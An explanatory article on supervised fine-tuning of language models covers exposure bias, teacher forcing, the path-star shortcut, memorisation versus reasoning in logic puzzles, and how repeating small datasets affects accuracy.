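# Memorisation and compounding errors in supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

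## What does fine-tuning on demonstrations train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model after its main training. Developers collect example responses, called demonstrations, from people or a stronger model, and train the model to predict them piece by piece. The method is simple, and most developers of chat assistants and coding agents use it at some stage. But the model can reproduce answers without the reasoning that produces them, or fit its examples too closely, and after making a mistake it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training examples.

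Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To generate a response, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and computes again. Pretraining, the main stage of training, runs the model over web pages, code and other documents and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the size of one current model's corpus as 45 trillion tokens.

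Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a sensible continuation, since quiz sheets often list similar questions in a row. SFT trains the model further on pairs of a prompt and a good response, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text.

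Take a prompt that asks for 1234 times 5678 with the steps written out. A demonstration might read:

```
1234 × 8    = 9872
1234 × 70   = 86380
1234 × 600  = 740400
1234 × 5000 = 6170000
Total       = 7006652
```

### The loss and the correct prefix

Call the prompt $x$ and the tokens of the demonstration $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The SFT loss for this one example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

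where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each term is a penalty for one token. It is zero if the model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 1, about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at one half and 4.6 at one in a hundred. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole response, the sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the complete demonstration. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the examples by many small changes to $\theta$.

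Pretraining uses the same loss function. According to Lambert, SFT differs in its data and a few settings. Developers mask the prompt, so that only the response tokens count towards the loss and the model does not learn to predict users' questions. They also use a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

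No term in the loss measures whether the final answer is right. If the demonstration has "Total" where the model gave "Sum" a higher probability, the model incurs the same kind of penalty as for a wrong digit in 9872. The loss can therefore fall considerably as the model learns layout, phrasing and the easy digits, before it has learnt to multiply.

The prompt and all the earlier tokens, which appear to the right of the bar, are together called the prefix. During training, every one of those earlier tokens comes from the demonstration. Suppose for simplicity that each digit is one token, and that training has reached the third digit of the first line. The prefix ends in "1234 × 8 = 98" and the target is 7, because 8 × 3 = 24, plus the 3 carried from 8 × 4 = 32, makes 27. If the model fails to carry the 3, it puts most of its probability on 4 and incurs a penalty. The prefix for the next prediction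 still ends in "987", because the demonstration supplies the 7 whatever the model predicted. Researchers call this use of the demonstration's tokens teacher forcing.

When the model is in use, no demonstration supplies the 7. The model writes 4 instead, and must continue from the line "1234 × 8 = 9842". Even if it does the remaining arithmetic correctly, its final answer is 7,006,622, which is 30 too low. It is debatable whether the model should continue consistently from 9842 or stop and correct the error, but a training set of correct multiplications has no examples of either, because none of its prefixes contain such an error.

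An SFT loss computed on correct demonstrations puts no direct constraint on what the model does after an error, so its behaviour there depends on what carries over from elsewhere, such as pretraining. The model still computes a probability for every next token after any prefix, including one that contains an error, and the pretraining text surely contained incorrect sums, some followed by corrections. Real demonstrations also sometimes contain errors.

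The general name for the mismatch between training on correct prefixes and generating from self-written ones is exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put it into symbols. Let $\ell(s)$ measure how far the model's next-token probabilities lie from the expert's after a prefix $s$. Training and use then add up the same quantity over different prefixes:

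$$\text{training: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\text{expert}}}\big[\ell(s_t)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{use: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\text{model}}}\big[\ell(s_t)\big]$$

Here $d_{\text{expert}}$ is the distribution of prefixes in the expert's writing, and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the distribution of prefixes in the model's own writing. The first sum is the SFT loss up to a constant that does not depend on the model, while the second describes what users experience. A small first sum makes a small second sum plausible but does not guarantee it. How much the two can differ over a long response is a theoretical question, and the answer is somewhat disputed.

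### The vocabulary of imitation learning

Roboticists encountered this problem before language modellers did, and much of the theory comes from them. Imitation learning is the study of how to act well in a sequence of decisions by copying an expert, without a score for success. Its simplest method is behaviour cloning, which means recording what the expert did in each situation and training a model to predict the expert's action from the situation by ordinary supervised learning. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular choice of loss, so SFT is a form of behaviour cloning. The terms correspond as follows, with a self-driving car, one of the classical applications, for comparison.

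| Term | Self-driving car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the view of the road at this moment | the prefix |
| Action | a turn of the wheel | the next token |
| Policy | the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | $p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{prefix})$ |
| Transition | the car moves | the token joins the end of the prefix |
| Horizon, $H$ | the number of steering decisions in the trip | the number of tokens in the response |
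| Rollout | a trip that the program drives alone | a complete response that the model writes alone |

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, formalise the problem as learning from $n$ recorded sequences of $H$ states and actions produced by an expert policy. The goal is a policy whose expected reward in its own rollouts falls as little as possible below the expert's. The expert need not be optimal. They also describe the familiar worry that small early deviations from the expert lead the learner to states where it imitates less accurately. Recordings of a careful driver show the middle of the lane thousands of times and the verge hardly ever, so a program that drifts a little towards the verge has few examples of how to steer from there.

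Generating plain text is simpler than driving in one respect, because the model's choice of token fully determines the next prefix, whereas a car's next position depends on the road and weather as well as the steering. This is not true of agents that call tools, since search results and error messages also enter the prefix.

### Reinforcement learning, and where SFT stands

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on its own rollouts. The model writes complete responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each response a reward, and an update makes the tokens of well-rewarded responses more likely. In the running example the scorer could be a few lines of code that award 1 for a total of 7,006,652 and 0 for anything else; for tasks without a checkable answer, developers train a second model to predict which response people would prefer. The objective is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot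 \mid x)}[r(x, y)]$, the average reward $r$ over responses that the model itself produces, often minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Every prefix in this kind of training is one that the model wrote, slips included. The price is a much thinner signal, since a reward of 0 gives no indication that the trouble began with a carry in the first line. (For this reason Lambert often treats the whole response as a single action, with a horizon of 1. The theory of compounding errors needs the finer count, one action per token or per step.)

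SFT usually comes before RL. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, set this pattern, starting from roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples, according to Lambert. By 2024, the open recipe Tülu 3 started from about a million, most of them written by other models. The order has stayed the same as the datasets have grown. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation as the "standard paradigm". On-policy distillation is a hybrid in which the student model writes the rollouts and a teacher model scores each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers the same developer's previous generation, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe training a set of specialist models, each with fine-tuning and then RL, and merging them into one through distillation.

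In Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), SFT also comes first, followed by distillation and then RL. The team trained for about one epoch, or one pass, on each SFT dataset. It also collected rollouts from Muse Spark, a larger Meta model, and kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold. This filter selects for success at the end of the task, so a rollout in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it can still pass.

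SFT is useful even though RL trains on the prefixes that matter, because RL can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. A base model that replies to a multiplication problem with three more problems will rarely earn a reward. SFT is not always necessary, however. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers took straight from the base model to RL. The resulting text was harder to read and mixed languages, and the developers put a supervised stage back in for the follow-up, DeepSeek-R1. Because these pipelines have many stages, nobody can tell from a finished assistant's mistakes alone which stage caused them. Evidence about SFT therefore has to come from models whose training history the experimenters know.

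### Memorisation, overfitting and two kinds of shift

Memorisation is the ability to reproduce training examples nearly word for word. It is different from overfitting, although in everyday speech the two words mean almost the same thing. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the working definitions. The most common test gives the model the beginning of a training example and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. A looser version counts the edits needed to turn the model's text into the original and accepts a match if the count is below some threshold.

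Both definitions can mistake arithmetic for memorisation. A model that can multiply will complete "1234 × 8 =" with 9872 without needing to have memorised the answer, but a string comparison would count it as memorised. Counterfactual memorisation, another definition in the same survey, avoids this problem by comparing a model that had the example in its training set with one that did not. If both models write 9872, including that example made no difference. Most studies use string matching instead because this comparison requires a second round of training.

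A model overfits when fitting the training set makes it perform worse on new examples. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, date the start of overfitting to the first epoch in which perplexity rises on a validation set, which consists of examples held back from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model can reproduce its training set while its predictions on new text are still improving, so *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) calls overfitting a sufficient but not a necessary condition for memorisation. Validation perplexity can be low even for a model whose output deteriorates badly after its first mistake, because researchers compute it with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from a correct prefix.

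Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. The literature often uses the term for two different situations. Task shift is a change in the problem's rules, subject or format. For example, a model trained on four-digit multiplications in ordinary notation undergoes task shift when it is asked for a product in base eight or given a multiplication as a word problem. Own-error shift is a change in the prefix caused by the model's own mistakes. It can occur even on a prompt from the training set, as soon as the model makes an error such as writing 9842. Own-error shift is narrower than exposure bias, which also covers self-written prefixes that are correct but worded differently from every demonstration.

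The two shifts can reinforce each other. A model makes more errors on an unfamiliar task, and each error makes the prefix less like those in its training data, so a poor score on a new task may result from both. Fixing one shift does not necessarily fix the other. For example, demonstrations of base-eight arithmetic do not give the model practice at recovering from a dropped carry, and practising recovery does not teach it the rules of base eight.

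Suppose a model has been through SFT on ten thousand correct multiplications. Has it learnt the procedure, or has it memorised answers and the look of a worked solution? Does what it learnt still work when the notation or the length of the numbers changes? Once it has written 9842, is the rest of the response off by 30, or by much more?

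## Can a model learn the answers without the reasoning behind them?

A model trained on worked multiplications could learn to multiply, memorise the totals, or pick up a cue in the prefix that reveals the next token. Researchers have studied this last possibility mostly on one small puzzle.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding problem that is very easy if one starts from the right end. Several separate paths, or arms, lead away from a start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. A graph with three arms might look like this:

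```
31 → 12 → 58 → 40
31 → 77 →  9 → 64
31 → 25 → 83 → 16
```

The prompt lists the nine edges (31 → 12, 12 → 58 and so on) in random order, followed by the start, 31, and the goal, say 64. The correct answer is 31, 77, 9, 64. A person would look for the edge that ends in 64, then the edge that ends in 9, and so on back to the start, then write the nodes in reverse order. Every graph has new numbers, so memorising one graph doesn't help with another.

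Teacher forcing removes most of this problem. When the model has to predict 9, its prefix already contains 77, and only one edge in the list starts at 77. The model can copy the other end of that edge without using the goal. It can predict 64 the same way. Only the first node after the start requires a search, because three edges start at 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying a Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

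Copying is easy, so the model learns it early, and from then on the later nodes contribute almost nothing to the loss. Node 9 is one step back from the goal and node 77 is two steps back, so a model that had to find 9 without help would be learning the first half of the search for 77. Once the model copies instead, the only remaining signal is whether the first node is right. If the search takes $l$ steps and the model has $|C|$ candidate operations for each, there are $|C|^l$ possible procedures, or 10,000 for ten candidates and four steps. A procedure with one wrong step scores no better than one with every step wrong, so nothing guides the model towards the correct one. This argument relies on simplifying assumptions, and at least one later result does not fit it.

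Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small GPT-style model, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which each model got the whole path right. Each path had five nodes, including the start.

| Arms | Chance | Small GPT | Mamba | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Large, path written backwards | GPT-2 Large, answer prefix hidden |
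|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |

With ordinary training, all three models reproduced their training answers perfectly but guessed on new graphs. GPT-2 Large could represent a solution, because it solved nearly every graph when the demonstrations gave the path backwards from the goal. It also did so when dummy tokens replaced the answer prefix during training, which made copying impossible, though the small models mostly failed to learn anything this way. To confirm the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model a randomly chosen first node. The models followed the arm from that node to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

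Neither kind of distribution shift can explain this. There is no task shift, because the test graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. There is also no own-error shift, because the model chooses the wrong node at the first real decision in the response, when the prefix is still entirely correct. The small GPT completed even paths of length 40 almost without error when given the correct first node, so compounding errors contribute very little to the failure.

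The usual measurements would also make such a model look better than it is. On the three-armed graph, a model that has learnt only to copy is 78% accurate under teacher forcing on the nodes after the start, but it completes only a third of the paths.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that a checking program added afterwards cannot fix a model with this problem, though it might fix one whose small errors accumulate. This seems too strong for the path-star graph. The program could rerun the model until the path ended at the goal, which would take about ten attempts on average with ten arms. But with several hidden decisions in a row, the number of attempts would multiply with each one.

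### How fragile the failure is

Later work has confirmed the result and narrowed it a good deal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with two million training examples. The models also failed when they had to predict only the first node, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had found. So the shortcut removes the help that the other nodes could have given in learning the first node, rather than interfering with that learning directly.

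Frydenlund then changed the prompt to put the question before the graph and list each arm's edges together and in order. With this layout, all eleven training runs succeeded at every size from two to five arms. The problem becomes much easier because the model can jump back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Part of the original difficulty therefore comes from having to reassemble the arms from a shuffled list, which is awkward for a model that reads only from left to right.

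In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) left the edges shuffled and still got ordinary left-to-right models to learn the task with teacher forcing. Several small changes worked on small graphs, including naming any node on the arm as the target during training, instead of always the last, and mixing paths of different lengths. Both leave the copying shortcut available. According to Frydenlund, they work because they add easier versions of the same search to the training set, and the model can build up from these to the full search. None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs, and in the original set-up, changing the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

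That set-up uses a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas some later papers generate new graphs for every batch. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes part of the variation in published success rates to this difference. The basic failure is still easy to produce. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a standard next-token model trained on graphs with five arms fits its training data, but its test accuracy stays at one in five.

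Another way to avoid the shortcut is to change the training target slightly. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one. This raised accuracy on two-armed graphs from 50% to 100%. They also tested a tree that branches at every node, where the copying trick fails. Next-token models improved on this tree with more data or more parameters, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the benefit cannot come only from blocking the shortcut. On 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one-token prediction to 87.5% with seven-token prediction.

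In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the demonstrations. In part of the training data, they inserted a fragment from later in the path before the first node, between two special markers. On five-node paths, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even when the model wrote the path directly at test time. With two arms and longer paths, accuracy stayed near 50% when the model answered directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own fragment of the path.

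It is unclear whether any of this matters for ordinary SFT. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained on novels would learn to invent arbitrary plot twists, because a writer plans the resolution before the conflict but writes it afterwards. They did not test this, and Frydenlund doubts that a result so sensitive to small changes in the task carries over. Polished demonstrations are a more plausible worry. If an expert works out a plan on scratch paper and records only the clean solution, the first line depends on work the model never sees, and every later line follows easily from the one before. Arithmetic has a mild version of the problem, since the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from all the others. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small model learnt three-digit addition from fewer examples when it wrote the last digit first.

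### Training on final answers alone

A demonstration can also give only the answer, without the reasoning. The model then has no steps to copy and has to do the whole derivation internally before it writes its first token.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long a derivation models can discover under these conditions in *The Depth Ceiling*. They again used star graphs but asked only for the first node, and they trained each model on a single path length so that it could not build up from easier cases. A small transformer managed paths with up to three nodes after the start, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed up to five. GPT-5.4, which they could not fine-tune, reached seven from a few examples in the prompt with its written reasoning switched off. The test is lenient, since a model passes if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

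When the small transformer failed to find the backward search, it memorised the training graphs. Large models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. But models trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight steps, so they could evidently carry out searches that were too long for them to discover through direct training. When Xu and colleagues wrote out the search steps in the demonstrations, the models solved 20-step paths after only 20 training updates.

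Answer-only training looks better on other problems. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ava and I are the same kind". If Ava were a knave, Ben would have to be a knight, but then his statement would be false, which a knight's can't be. So Ava is a knight and Ben is a knave. A solution must label all the characters so that every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false.

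A program can generate such puzzles in any number, solve them and write out the reasoning. It can also alter them slightly and compute the new answer. If Ava says "Ben is a knight" instead, both of them are knights. A model that has merely stored the answer to the first puzzle will probably get the second one wrong. Xie and colleagues turn this into a memorisation score, the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not consistently after small changes:

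$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{still correct after changes}}{\text{total}}.$$

If a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after they are changed, its score is 0.5. This kind of memorisation differs from reproducing a text word for word. The score is an imperfect measure of it, because a model that reasons correctly most of the time, but not always, will also fail some changed puzzles by chance. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones is more useful, and they were generally higher on the training puzzles.

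The experiments fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, usually with 1,000 training puzzles for each size. One group of models trained only on answers, and the other also trained on the reasoning steps. In both groups, GPT-4o-mini reached nearly 100% accuracy on the easier training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation score reached roughly 50%. Changing a statement in a puzzle lowered accuracy more than rewording the puzzle did. Swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, reduced accuracy to nearly zero, though the usual associations of the word "knight" may explain this as much as memorisation does.

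The models trained only on answers still got better at new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen puzzles of the same size, up from near zero. It also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. The training set contained no puzzles of those sizes, so memorised answers can hardly explain the gain.

Memorisation and reasoning also increased together. As training went on, a larger share of the training puzzles counted as memorised, while the model became less likely to fail slightly changed versions of the puzzles it had solved. These can both happen if the number of solved puzzles rises fast enough. If a model first solves 40 puzzles in 100 and fails changed versions of 30 of them, its memorisation score is 0.30. If it later solves all 100 and fails changed versions of 50, the score rises to 0.50, but the share of solved puzzles that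 it fails when they are changed falls from three quarters to one half.

Two further experiments support the view that answer-only training taught some reasoning. Xie and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements about a puzzle using the fine-tuned Llama3-8B's internal activations, and at the best layers it was almost perfectly accurate. They measured this accuracy on the same 400 statements used to fit the classifier, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the classifier did much worse on the original model's activations. They also trained Llama3-8B on answers that all contained at least one error, and it still improved on new puzzles, probably because it learnt from the characters whose roles were correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when at most half were.

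Adding reasoning steps to the demonstrations generally raised accuracy further, especially with 10,000 puzzles. But Llama3-8B learnt poorly from 1,000 or fewer worked examples, and GPT-4o-mini, after training on eight-person solutions, sometimes got stuck in a loop of assumptions and contradictions on two-person puzzles. Even flawed steps were of some use. With one wrong step in every demonstration, GPT-4o-mini learnt more slowly and ended up less accurate than with correct steps. Shuffling the steps did more harm, but the model's accuracy on new puzzles still rose during training. The correct final answers probably account for much of that gain. The difference between correct and corrupted steps is better evidence that the model used the logic of the demonstrations, but it does not settle whether the steps also help when the rules of the task change.

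### Style and facts from a stronger model

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the raters had not noticed the difference.

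Unlike an answer reached by a method, a fact such as a minor politician's birthplace can't be derived from the question. The model must either know it from pretraining or memorise it during fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers the model did not already know. The model learnt these examples more slowly than the others. Once it had learnt them, it gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learnt. A plausible explanation is that such demonstrations train the model to state an answer whether or not it has any basis for one.

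These experiments used old, fairly weak models, and neither shows what a current model would learn from a stronger model's full written reasoning. More recent work has complicated the idea that a model stores new facts as a plain list. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the path-star task with one enormous graph that the model had to memorise during training. Some examples stated a single edge. Others gave the last node of an arm, and the model had to produce the path to it. At test time it had to do the same for arms whose full path had never appeared in training.

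Models trained only on the edges and on the first nodes of 75% of the arms picked the right first node for the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. By the exponential argument, learning the first node alone should be hopeless here. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the models' success to how they stored the edges. In a plain lookup table, each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, a separate matrix $W$ records which pairs belong together, and the score for moving from $u$ to $v$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v)$. The trained models behaved more as if the score were $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$, with the vectors for nodes on the same arm close together. Finding the start of an arm from its end then takes a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

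This arrangement appeared even in models trained only on single edges. Memorised facts can therefore support conclusions that no demonstration contained. The same closeness might also lead a model to output connections that do not exist, a risk that Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention but do not test. They trained their models from scratch on artificial graphs, and describe the results for comparable tasks in natural language as mixed.

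### Telling a copied answer from a derived one

Accuracy on the training problems cannot distinguish reasoning from memorisation, and a high score on new problems is evidence of reasoning only if those problems really are new. The experiments above suggest more direct checks, which also work for multiplication. The simplest is to change a problem slightly and check the model's response against the new correct answer. A model that gets 1234 × 5678 right but fails on 1234 × 5679 and similar products has probably memorised the first answer.

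A second check is to alter the prefix, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did when they supplied a random first node. One could give the model the faulty line "1234 × 8 = 9842", followed by three correct lines, and let it write the total. If it writes 7,006,622, it has added up the lines it was given. If it writes the true product, 7,006,652, without commenting on the error, then the written steps did not determine the answer, and the model either remembered the total or computed it some other way. Repeating the test on products that are certainly absent from the training set would help to distinguish these two explanations. Passing the test does not prove that the model understands the task, since the path-star models' problem was precisely that they followed whatever prefix they received.

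One model can derive some answers and recall others, so a verdict on the model as a whole may still be too coarse. Xie and colleagues labelled each training puzzle that a model solved by whether the model could still solve it after small changes, then tried to predict the label from the text of the puzzle, the reasoning or the response. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifier scored 0.787 for GPT-4o-mini trained with reasoning steps and 0.629 for the version trained only on answers. The text therefore only partly indicates which answers the model derived and which it recalled.

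## When does memorising the training examples do harm?

A model can memorise its training examples and still improve on new ones, as the experiments on logic puzzles showed. The traditional sign of overtraining is a rising loss on held-out examples, and the textbook advice is to stop training as soon as that loss starts to rise.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's held-out loss began to worsen after one epoch of SFT. OpenAI's researchers trained for 16 epochs anyway, because the extra training improved both people's ratings and the scores of a reward model, which predicts such ratings.

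### How the loss can rise while the answers stay right

Suppose 1234 × 5678 has two equally good worked solutions, one starting from the units digit of 5678 and the other from the thousands digit, and experts use each half the time. A model that gives each solution a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on any held-out demonstration. A second model gives 0.99 to the units-first solution and 0.01 to the other, so its loss is 0.01 on units-first demonstrations and 4.61 on the rest, or about 2.31 on average. The second model's average loss is more than three times the first's, but both models always reach the correct answer, 7,006,652.

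If $q$ is the probability of the units-first solution, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log q - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q).$$

This is lowest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, while accuracy is 100% throughout.

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1 because most training problems come with only one demonstration. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trace this to the gradient of the loss. A model gives each possible token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j - 1$ for the demonstrated token and $p_j$ for every other token. Each update therefore raises the demonstrated token's score and lowers the scores of all the others, including those that would have led to an equally valid solution.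 After many passes, the model strongly favours one way of solving each problem and gives a very low probability to a held-out demonstration that takes another way.

The loss would rise just as much if the model gave a probability of 0.99 to a wrong solution. So a rising held-out loss can mean either that the model has dropped some harmless alternatives or that it has become confident in its mistakes.

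### Could the model solve the problem before it memorised it?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, looked for a better signal in the training problems. They fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Several runs ended with near-perfect accuracy on the training problems but very different accuracy on new ones. The runs differed in how they reached that training accuracy. On some training problems, the model first found the right answer with its own wording and steps, and only later began to reproduce the demonstration. On others, it gave wrong answers until it began to reproduce the memorised demonstration.

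To measure this, Kang and colleagues sampled responses to each training problem after every epoch and computed the share with the correct final answer, $\text{Acc}_m$ for epoch $m$. They also computed the perplexity of the demonstration, $\text{Perp}_m$. If it was no higher than a threshold $p$, they counted the demonstration as memorised and set the accuracy for that epoch to zero. The pre-memorisation accuracy of the problem after epoch $m$ is then

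$$\min\Big\{\max_{m' \le m}\ \text{Acc}_{m'} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Perp}_{m'} > p],\ \ \text{Acc}_m\Big\},$$

which is the best accuracy the model reached without having memorised the demonstration, capped at its present accuracy.

For example, a model might train on two multiplication problems for three epochs. Over the first two epochs, its accuracy rises from 30% to 70% on the first problem and from 0% to 10% on the second. By the third, it has memorised both demonstrations, and its ordinary training accuracy is 100% on both problems. The pre-memorisation accuracies are 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4, so the predicted accuracy on new problems is about 40%.

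Such predictions were close to the actual test accuracy across runs with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and amounts of data. Average pre-memorisation accuracy explained 94% of the variation in test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH for Llama, and 97% and 88% respectively for Gemma. These figures are slightly optimistic because Kang and colleagues chose $p$ to maximise the match. However, a threshold calibrated on one to three runs also worked on other runs with the same model and dataset. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so the results do not cover task shift.

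The measure also identifies individual answers that are fragile. Kang and colleagues made the model begin its response to a training problem with "First" or "We know that", which the demonstration did not contain. A model that can solve the problem should still reach the right answer, but accuracy dropped considerably, and most on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. (The memorisation score for logic puzzles uses a similar idea, but changes the puzzle instead of the response.) When Kang and colleagues collected new training examples that resembled these weak problems, instead of collecting examples at random, they needed about half as much data to reach a given accuracy on GSM8K and two thirds as much on the easier MATH problems.

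The gap between reproducing training data and using it can be much wider when the data consists of facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), fine-tuned models recalled at least 98% of the facts in their training data. But when the training set had 100 facts or more, they correctly answered only 8 to 18% of questions that required chaining facts together.

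### Repeating a small dataset

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer with plenty of demonstrations should show each one to the model only once, as would follow if memorisation were harmful in itself. The demonstrations contained long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Every run had 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and the runs differed only in how many different examples the model saw. The table gives average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The numbers in brackets are the percentage of training tokens for which the model ranked the demonstrated token first under teacher forcing.

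| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

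Kopiczko and colleagues found that sixteen passes over 3,200 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of one pass over 51,200. After sixteen passes, the two larger models had memorised their training sets almost completely, and held-out loss had risen substantially over those passes. The single pass lost even though the learning rate was tuned for it and then used for all the other runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also reports that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000.

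Repetition eventually harmed the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B peaked at eight epochs and had lost more than half its accuracy by 128, while Olmo3-7B stayed level. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly. This seems a reasonable rule for the two larger models, but it would stop training slightly late for Qwen3-4B.

Olmo3-7B lost some accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, both when it trained repeatedly on 200 examples and when it trained once on a correspondingly larger number. The loss was smaller with repetition.

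It is less clear that repetition taught the models to reason better. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response has no answer. On GPQA, the share of correct answers among finished responses was 43.0% after one epoch, 45.7% after four and 40.6% after sixteen, so the whole gain on this test came from finishing more often. The reasoning may still have improved, because a model that rarely finishes may do so mainly on the easier questions.

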